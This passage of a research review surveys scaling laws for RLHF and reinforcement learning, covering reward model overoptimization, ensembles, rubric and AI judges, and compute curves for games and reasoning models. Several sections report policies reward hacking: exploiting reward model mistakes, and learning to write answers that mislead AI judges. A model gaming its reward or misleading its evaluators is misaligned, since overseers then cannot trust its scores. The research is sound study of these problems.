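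Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Policies with weak penalties often performed best after a quarter of the training data. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized little or not at all when trained with IPO. Policy size mattered more than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the policy is also its own reward model.

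One cause is that comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so can one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

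The reinforcement learning formula described the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. So the results confirm the rise and fall, and that d is a useful variable, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas. Neither formula can hold at every distance, because a win rate cannot drop below zero.

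### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with public models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

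Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all five give a second answer 1.2. The first answer ranks higher by average score, 1.4 to 1.2, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.2 to 0.9, and by the average minus half the variance, 1.2 to 1.08.

Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. When they chose the best of 12,500 answers, an ensemble gave a gold reward about 75% higher than a single reward model with noisy labels, and about 30% higher without noise. In this setting, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably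 lowered the gold reward.

Training several reward models takes more compute than training one, though some versions of the method reduce the extra compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall with another family of models and reports that one network with three output layers did about as well as three separate networks.

Ensembles of reward models cannot remove errors that all their members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that models with separate pretraining made better ensembles than ones that differed only in later training, but policies still exploited errors common to all of them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the policy approaches the best one for the members' average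 reward, so any bias in that average also biases the policy.

Another method, from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), penalizes unfamiliar answers. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers the score of answers where the prediction is poor. The performance of ordinary best-of-n again rose and then fell as n increased, while the cautious version kept improving. The point where performance starts to fall therefore depends on how developers use a reward model as well as on its size and data, and coefficients fitted for one procedure won't carry over to another.

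### A law for the number of comparisons

In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tried to fill the gap that the irregular effect of data had left in the 2022 law. It starts from a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is K nats, its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The minimum over t is σ√(2K), which explains the √KL pattern.

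The comparisons set another limit. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and it carries no information about any others. The expected best of that many draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The gain therefore scales as

√(min(log M, K))

The gain is limited by the smaller of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and K, the distance the policy moves in nats. A developer with ten times the comparisons should therefore let the policy move about 2.3 nats further, since a smaller increase wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

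To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each reward model, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80%. When the labels were noisy, log M did slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger proxies, statistical tests on data without noise favored √(log M).

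Returns diminish quickly whichever of the two is right. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%, and ten times more would add another 9%. The experiment also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot do.

Collecting new comparisons from the improved policy may help more than adding to the old set. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to calculate the effect of splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds and training a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward rises by βd·log k. In the earlier example, two rounds instead of one would raise it from 1.48 to 2.50. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that overoptimization shrank each time, but improvements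 began to level off after three rounds. The formula also implies some slowing, since log k rises by 0.69 from one round to two and by 0.29 from three to four.

### From a gold model to people

The main objection to this work, which Gao and colleagues raise themselves, is that a law measured with a gold model standing in for human judgment may not hold for people. Their gold and proxy models share a design and may share mistakes, so the gold model may fail to penalize some of what the policy exploits. Their labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels.

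The consistency of preference labels affects whether overoptimization shows up. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained and judged policies with three sources of preferences: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of its training labels flipped. With the crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued. The simulated pool reproduced this pattern, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though it agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. Its labels were much more consistent than people's, and anyone relying on them would have concluded that the policies could safely train for much longer.

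Stiennon and colleagues and *AlpacaFarm* both found the rise and fall with human judges, so it is not an artifact of using a network as the judge. The formulas have less support. Rafailov and colleagues came closest to testing them with human data, but people supplied only the training labels and GPT-4 was the judge. None of these studies fitted either formula to human verdicts, so there are no values of α and β for people.

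Cost was a good reason for the design in 2022, but it no longer looks decisive. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers cost $242 per policy judged, and the resulting win rate had a standard error of about 1.7 points. At that price, ten curves with 20 points each would cost about $48,000. The measurements would be coarse, but probably precise enough to show whether human win rates peak at the same place as a gold model's scores.

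More human labels would not solve the whole problem, because people sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a policy can learn to exploit that too. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since their experiments treat the gold reward as correct by definition and so leave out such errors. They also expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the law may break down for policies that can.

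## 2024 to 2026: tests of whether RLHF as a whole scales

Developers buy more labels or train larger reward models to get a better policy, but formulas for reward model accuracy and for overoptimization each describe only part of the process. In December 2024, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI varied most parts of the process in turn and measured the resulting policies on ordinary benchmarks.

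### A test with more than 20 models

They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Most experiments started from the same 9-billion-parameter policy, which had learned to imitate good answers but had not yet had any reinforcement learning. During training, the policy wrote between 1 and 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The table gives benchmark scores in percent:

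| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

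MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, GPQA difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench programming problems. Training with four answers per prompt and the smaller reward model raised the average score by 1.6 points. Increasing the number of answers from four to sixteen added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger. Hou and colleagues saw most of the improvement between one and four answers, and recommend using four to eight. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm moved the averages by at most 0.3 points.

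All five benchmarks have definite answers. RLHF scaled worst on AlignBench, a test of open-ended chat, where human preferences matter most. Scores fell when the policy trained with 16 answers per prompt, and the smaller reward model produced the better policy. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

More prompts didn't help much either. As the policy trained on a set of over 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but benchmark scores rose quickly and then leveled off.

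The reward models could pick out better answers than the policies learned to write. Best-of-n, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers, raised the average on four reasoning benchmarks much more than reinforcement learning with n answers per prompt did. This comparison favors best-of-n, which generates n answers to every question while a trained policy generates one, but the policies still did not learn some of what the reward models had learned. The reward models kept improving with more data. In a test on mathematics, they improved almost linearly with the number of different questions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones.

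Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy gained less from optimization. Part of the decline may be due to higher starting scores. The smallest policy started at about 32% on these three tests, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. For a policy that started at 71%, a gain of 1.9 points would remove the same share.

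Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF does not scale as effectively as pretraining. They suggest inaccurate reward models and the methods used to train the policy as possible causes.

### Why six million prompts did no better than one million

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a similar limit at ByteDance in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million did not improve the policy. Its test score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

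They traced the limit to two problems. One was reward hacking, in which the policy exploits mistakes in the reward, leading to overoptimization. Programs checked some answers, such as code. For other tasks, a reward model compared each answer with a reference, either a known solution or, if there was none, the best of several answers from the starting policy. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean the policy nearly always beat its reference. When the team read the answers, many were worse than the reference, and the highest-scoring ones showed the most frequent and severe hacking.

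The other problem was that the policy's answers became more alike throughout training. A policy that writes similar answers is less likely to produce a better one.

The length of time that training helped depended on the source of the reward. Scores rose for the whole run on tasks checked by programs, until about step 2,800 on tasks with known solutions as references, and until about step 2,100 on tasks without known solutions. The team therefore trained on code first, then added mathematics, and later the remaining tasks.

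They also kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and combined these with the original million. Low-scoring prompts were harder for the policy and offered less opportunity for reward hacking. Compared with training on the original prompts alone, the two changes together raised the overall test score from 37.7 to 38.8 for a policy with about 25 billion parameters, and from 49.7 to 50.8 for one with about 150 billion. Human evaluators' scores for the larger policy rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

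Performance fell when the team kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, and they conclude that good prompts are scarce. But each increase also added prompts with higher rewards, which were the most vulnerable to reward hacking. Because the quality of the prompts changed along with the quantity, the experiment doesn't show what adding more of the best prompts would do.

Shen, Liu and colleagues also report that RLHF was only about as good as choosing the best of five answers from the starting policy. Best-of-five moves the output just 0.8 nats from the starting policy, so this is a small gain from a full training run. The result is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that policies learn only part of what reward models capture.

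### Whether a plateau rules out a law

Neither study rules out a law for gains from RLHF. Hou and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt by a factor of 16 and compared two sizes of reward model in most experiments, whereas Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law for compute to data covering about eight orders of magnitude. Over a short range, very different curves fit equally well. With the smaller reward model, the average gain was 1.6 points with 4 answers and 2.3 with 16. A power law through these two gains predicts 3.3 points with 64 answers, and a log-linear law predicts 3.0. If each fourfold increase adds half as much as the one before, the prediction is about 2.7. Telling these curves apart would require a run with four times as many answers per prompt as the largest one, and benchmarks precise enough to detect differences of a few tenths of a point.

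A plateau is also expected when the reward model stays fixed, because in Gao and colleagues' formulas the reward model limits how high true quality can rise. Such a plateau doesn't rule out a scaling law, just as the early plateau of Hestness and colleagues' smaller speech network didn't. To look for a law in RLHF, researchers would have to increase the size of the reward model, the number of its labels and the amount of policy training together, then measure how the height of the plateau changes.

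The training recipe also affects how long a policy keeps improving. In the ByteDance experiments, the policy trained on the original prompts stopped improving after about 2,000 steps, while the one trained with the selected prompts improved until about 4,000. Khatri and colleagues have fitted sigmoid curves to reinforcement learning results on tasks where programs can check the answers, so reinforcement learning is not inherently unpredictable.

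This defense shows only that a scaling law could exist. It doesn't provide a formula, and a developer using the 2024 recipe would still get little from spending more.

### Labels collected during training

Hou and colleagues trained the reward model on a fixed set of answers, and the policy's answers then became less like that set. Collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers keeps the reward model's training data close to the answers it has to score.

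In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) cite Hou and colleagues' result and ask whether a different technique would scale better. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter policy in several ways with up to 200,000 labels. In the offline version, all the labels were for answers from the starting policy. In the online version, the team updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. Adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal prevented this.

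The most efficient version also chose which answers to have labeled. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer would win in each possible pair. The method then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions differed most. When a prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, the method chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a label on the first pair provides more information.

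With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched the offline version's result with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues then fitted a curve to each:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the share of comparisons that the trained policy wins against the starting policy, n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The share of losses, 1 − w, is therefore a power law in n that starts at 50% when n = a. The researchers extrapolate both curves and expect 1 million labels with their method to match 1 billion offline.

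That forecast depends on the two methods having very different exponents. If the saving is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels, it can reach a thousandfold at 1 million only if the online exponent is about 2.2 times the offline one (ln 5,000 / ln 50). In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, better designs lowered the error without changing the exponent. The forecast also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times its largest number of labels and assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If either levels off at a lower win rate, the saving could be far from a thousandfold.

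The tenfold saving was measured with simulated preference labels. The simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, also judged the results. It sampled each label from its estimated probabilities, so its labels were inconsistent in the way people's are. Even so, the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting policy as often as the simulator did.

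Active selection accounts for some of the saving, but new labels help even without it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a simulated annotator labeled answers to 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. Reward models trained only on the latest round's labels produced much better policies by the fourth round than in the first, although the number of labels was the same. Combining the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so these results may not carry over to large models.

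*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team collected new human preferences and user data, retrained the reward models and updated the chatbot. They tested each of the eight versions released after the public launch against the existing chatbot in a week-long randomized trial. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of how many people used the chatbot and up to 19.4% on a measure of how much they used it.

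Version 12 was the exception, with use among real users falling by 2.9%. The reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, a higher rate than for any successful version, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. The team now treats reward model win rates above 65% as a warning of overoptimization. This is evidence that a very high proxy reward can accompany a worse product. It doesn't give a scaling law, because the data and training methods changed between versions and the researchers fitted no curve. The test also measured engagement, which is not the same as answer quality.

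### Rubrics and AI judges

For tasks such as medical advice or fiction, developers increasingly use another language model as the judge, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is the total weight of the good qualities present and the bad qualities avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a medical rubric gives 3 points for advising a visit to a doctor, 2 for listing side effects and 5 for not stating a wrong dose. An answer that omits only the side effects scores 8/10. If it also cites an invented study, it still scores 8/10, even with a more accurate judge, because no criterion covers invented studies.

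Rubrics can nevertheless improve on a single overall grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, over training with a judge model's direct ratings. Results also varied less with the size of the judge.

A fixed rubric has the same weakness as a fixed reward model: a policy can keep improving on it while overall quality falls. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to write stories that met a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. The researchers therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight. A frozen copy of the starting policy compared pairs of stories on each criterion.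 Trained this way, a 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving for over 1,000 steps, while one trained with scores from a fixed rubric leveled off within a few hundred. Human judges preferred stories from the policy trained with changing criteria to the starting policy's 70.5% of the time. The changing criteria explain only part of the gain, since pairwise comparisons on a fixed rubric gave a win rate of 69.6% on one fiction benchmark, compared with 73.9% for the full method.

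In Motwani and colleagues' experiments, larger policies gained more. The win rate over the starting policy rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, though they fitted no curve. Size can't be the only factor, since a 3-billion-parameter model from another family reached 76.4%. Hou and colleagues found the opposite trend. A likely reason is that they kept the reward model fixed, while Motwani and colleagues used a copy of the policy as the judge, so the judge grew with the policy. The two studies also measure gains differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

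The evidence on judge size is mixed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with up to 72 billion parameters and finds that the largest trained the best chat policy once style was taken into account, while the 7-billion-parameter model tended to reward longer answers. But in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached a rubric score of 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge. Those two judges worked differently, so a scaling law based on judge size alone would omit an important variable.

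Scores from AI judges can also rise because policies learn to mislead the judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained by judges that reasoned before deciding scored well with a larger reference judge by learning to write answers that misled it. The same answers also scored well on a popular benchmark that uses other AI judges. A curve fitted to such scores could extrapolate perfectly while predicting only how well policies mislead judges.

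Raychev and colleagues fitted a log-linear formula to the results of 16 creative-writing runs. With judges that answer immediately, doubling the policy's size adds 176 Elo points and doubling the judge's size adds 136, enough to win about 69% of comparisons. For judges that reason first, the figures are 119 and 116. The formula explains 95.2% of the variation, but it has six fitted coefficients, and the researchers describe it as a summary of the runs rather than a prediction. It is also less accurate for the largest judges. With judges that answer immediately, the formula gives a gain of about 246 points for going from 4 billion to 14 billion judge parameters, but the actual gain was 163. No run paired the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, with the largest judge, so it is unknown whether the gains from larger policies and larger judges add together, even within the range of sizes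 studied.

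## 2021 to 2025: fitted curves for reinforcement learning compute

Researchers fitted curves for reinforcement learning compute in games several years before they did so for language models. A game's rules set the reward, so a policy has no reward model whose mistakes it can exploit. Before fitting the curves, researchers had to find a measure of performance that changes smoothly, because ordinary game scores often don't.

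### Playing strength in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. In AlphaZero, a network plays against itself, and a search through possible moves strengthens its play. Jones varied network size, training length and board size, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9.

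Performance was measured by Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Between random play and perfect play, ten times the compute added about 500 points on every board. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros reported the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. They pointed out that Elo is proportional to the logarithm of playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds, so a log-linear law for Elo is a power law for strength. At 500 points per tenfold increase, strength grows as C^1.25, where C is compute, and a player with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two thirds, which is also the win rate if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins.

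The law extended to harder versions of the game. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, and curves fitted to small boards predicted the curves for larger ones.

The straight line describes the best network at each level of compute. Each individual training run followed an S-shaped curve, climbing from random play to a plateau. A developer who extends one run will therefore stop seeing gains at a level of compute well below the point where the line ends.

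### Why game scores needed a new unit

Many games have no opponent and are scored only by points. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, a policy earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Scoring 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The average score rises unevenly with compute because of how the designers awarded points, so there is no reason for such a score to follow a power law.

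*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in a family needs to reach that score. Suppose a medium-sized network first averages 12 points after 10^15 operations, a larger one needs 3 × 10^15, and a smaller one never reaches that average. Any policy that averages 12 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10^15.

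By this definition, the best intrinsic performance for a given amount of compute is simply that amount of compute, so that relationship can't count as evidence for a law. The evidence is in how intrinsic performance, I, depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of interactions with the game, E:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the network plays more, much as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula for text. The researchers found that their formula fitted results from three simple video games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of identifying handwritten digits.

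The formula implies that the best model size grows as a power of compute. The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the video games, about 0.76 for Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents, because the learning curves were noisy and the measurements came from partway through long runs instead of from a run planned for each budget. The amount of training needed differed between tasks far more than the exponent did. For the best use of compute, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits.

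Researchers obtain intrinsic performance by looking up which run reached a given score, so it cannot forecast a score that no model has reached. Forecasting such a score requires a measure that is itself smooth. For CoinRun, a game that a policy either wins or loses, Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 on the easy setting and 0.48 on the hard one. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the ratio by 60% and 67% respectively.

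Solving for the success rate p gives

p = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

with B equal to 0.40 or 0.48. This is the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues later fitted to language models, with a starting pass rate of zero and a ceiling of 100%. A power law and an S-shaped curve can thus describe the same data in different units.

### Forecasting unseen performance in games

In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, adapted Elo to games for one player. Two policies attempt the same levels, and the higher scorer on a level counts as its winner. The team, at Google DeepMind, fitted log-linear laws to runs of up to 10^17 operations in StarPilot and in Craftax, a harder game of exploration and combat. They then trained larger policies:

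| Game | Compute (operations) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An error of 80 Elo points changes the predicted win rate by about 11 percentage points. Lines fitted to the average score extrapolated much worse. But both Elo forecasts at 10^19 were too high. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 100 points, less than half of the 224 that the law predicts, so the line may have begun to bend. Elo is also relative to the other policies in the comparison, so even with a perfect forecast we wouldn't know which tasks a policy will be able to do.

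Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law can cover every environment. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Around 3 × 10^14, policies were learning to enter a dungeon and forgetting how to fight. The researchers suspect that swapping one skill for another needs no more capacity, so the smaller model benefited from the extra practice it got from the same compute. Even when the overall trend is smooth, small runs in some ranges of compute can therefore suggest the wrong model size.

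### Reasoning models and checkable answers

OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* includes two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute in one plot and of the compute used to answer in the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a logarithmic compute axis makes gains that require exponentially more compute look like ordinary steady progress.

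OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so outsiders can estimate the slope but not how much compute any point represents. It is also unclear what the training axis measures. In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Epoch AI concludes that it cannot be total training compute, because OpenAI would then have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining. The plots are good evidence that more reinforcement learning helped over the range shown, but they include no formula, ceiling or testable forecast.

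DeepSeek, a Chinese company, disclosed more in 2025 about its reasoning model R1. Khatri and colleagues describe DeepSeek's work as the first comprehensive study of training such models mainly by reinforcement learning, without relying on reward models. A version called R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Because this share was so small, developers could multiply reinforcement learning compute many times over, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. They had no published law for predicting how much the extra compute would improve their models.

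### Ceilings and efficiency

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a curve relating reinforcement learning compute to performance. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They fitted a sigmoid to these pass rates, with ceiling A, steepness B and midpoint C_mid, the compute that brings half of the total gain.

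They had two reasons for preferring a sigmoid besides its much better prediction of the ceiling. Earlier studies had found that sigmoids gave better predictions for measures with an upper limit. A power law with a ceiling also fails at low compute, so fitting one means discarding early measurements. Reinforcement learning runs provide few measurements to begin with, and the fit for their longest run used about 75.

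Repeating one run three times moved the fitted ceiling by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the researchers treat differences of up to 2 points as noise. The standard setup in this table uses 768 answers per update and lets the model write up to about 14,000 tokens. The last column follows from the fitted constants:

| Setup | Ceiling, A | Steepness, B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by 16,000 GPU-hours |
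| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 | 97% |
| 2,048 answers per update | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 | 66% |
| Outputs of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 | 66% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 | 90% |

Training with longer outputs or larger batches performs worse at first but reaches a higher final performance. A developer who compared setups directly after a few thousand GPU-hours would therefore choose the wrong one. The most practical use of fitted curves is to avoid this mistake by comparing the setups' performance ceilings. The larger model had a higher ceiling without the slow start, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

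Numerical precision and the choice of loss function also changed the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the policy compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Two newer loss functions, GSPO and CISPO, reached much higher ceilings than an older one, DAPO. With DAPO, the ceiling depended on a setting that limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

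By contrast, some choices mostly affected efficiency: how the researchers averaged the loss over answers, how they rescaled rewards, whether they penalized long answers and how they scheduled the work. In the faster schedule, processors that write answers receive each new version of the policy immediately, even in the middle of an answer, which reduces idle time.

The two kinds of choice are not cleanly separated. Khatri and colleagues list how training problems are selected among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but in their own test, dropping problems that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the ceilings stayed within the 2-point margin, including those for the older loss function and the less precise arithmetic.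 The ceiling therefore seems to depend on the whole recipe, and a change that raises it in one recipe may do little in another. The first round of tests also lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, by which point even the standard ScaleRL run has made only about 70% of its eventual gain, so the ceilings from that round rely more on extrapolation.

### How demanding the forecasts were

The best-known test is a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, in which a sigmoid fitted to the first half matched the second half. The fitted constants imply that the policy had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000, a rise of at most about 3 percentage points whatever the starting pass rate. A forecast of no further improvement would have been nearly as accurate. The test is still strong evidence against the rival power law, which predicted a ceiling of 100%, but only weak evidence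 that the sigmoid has exactly the right shape. Refitting the sigmoid to the whole run moved its ceiling from 64.5% to 65.5%.

The run with the larger model was a harder test. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to its first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. By the same calculation, the pass rate could rise by up to 6 points. The results again followed the curve.

The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass over the training problems, when the pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line. This omission matters little for stable runs, since including the early part of the longest run left its fitted ceiling unchanged at 64.5%. But in less stable setups, where a developer would most want a warning, early results often leveled off too soon or departed from the curve.

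Some recipes don't follow the curve for long. One based on DeepSeek's method became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as the length limit cut off more of its answers. Khatri and colleagues say their main aim was to find recipes that scale predictably, not to predict every recipe. Their success shows that reinforcement learning can be made predictable, but a developer can't assume that a new recipe will scale predictably.

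The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Results on AIME followed a similar trend, but runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while their validation pass rate kept rising. An accurate forecast of the validation curve would not have shown that stall. Each curve holds only for one model and one training set, so a developer can't use it to predict how much a larger model would gain.

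### A law across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did include model size. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their "test loss", L, is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong. They fitted

log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

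Here N is the number of parameters, C is compute, and E(N) sets the level of each model's line and is not an irreducible loss. For a given model, the error rate falls as a power of compute with exponent k. Larger models have larger exponents, but k approaches a limit, K_max, and reaches half of it when the model has N₀ parameters. Fitting base models of up to 32 billion parameters gave K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion, which imply:

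| Parameters | k | Reduction in error rate from ten times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0.152 | 30% |

The predicted exponent for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched its actual rate of improvement. This was an extrapolation, but only to a model about twice the size of the largest one in the fit. The formula also provides no way to calculate E(N) for a larger model, so it can be used to predict how fast that model will improve but not how good it will be.

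The same formula fitted four Llama 3 models, but with different constants. K_max was between 0.07 and 0.09, so at that maximum ten times the compute would remove less than a fifth of the errors. Tan and colleagues take the fit as a sign that the pattern is general. But a developer needs the constants to make a forecast, and has to measure them again for each model family.

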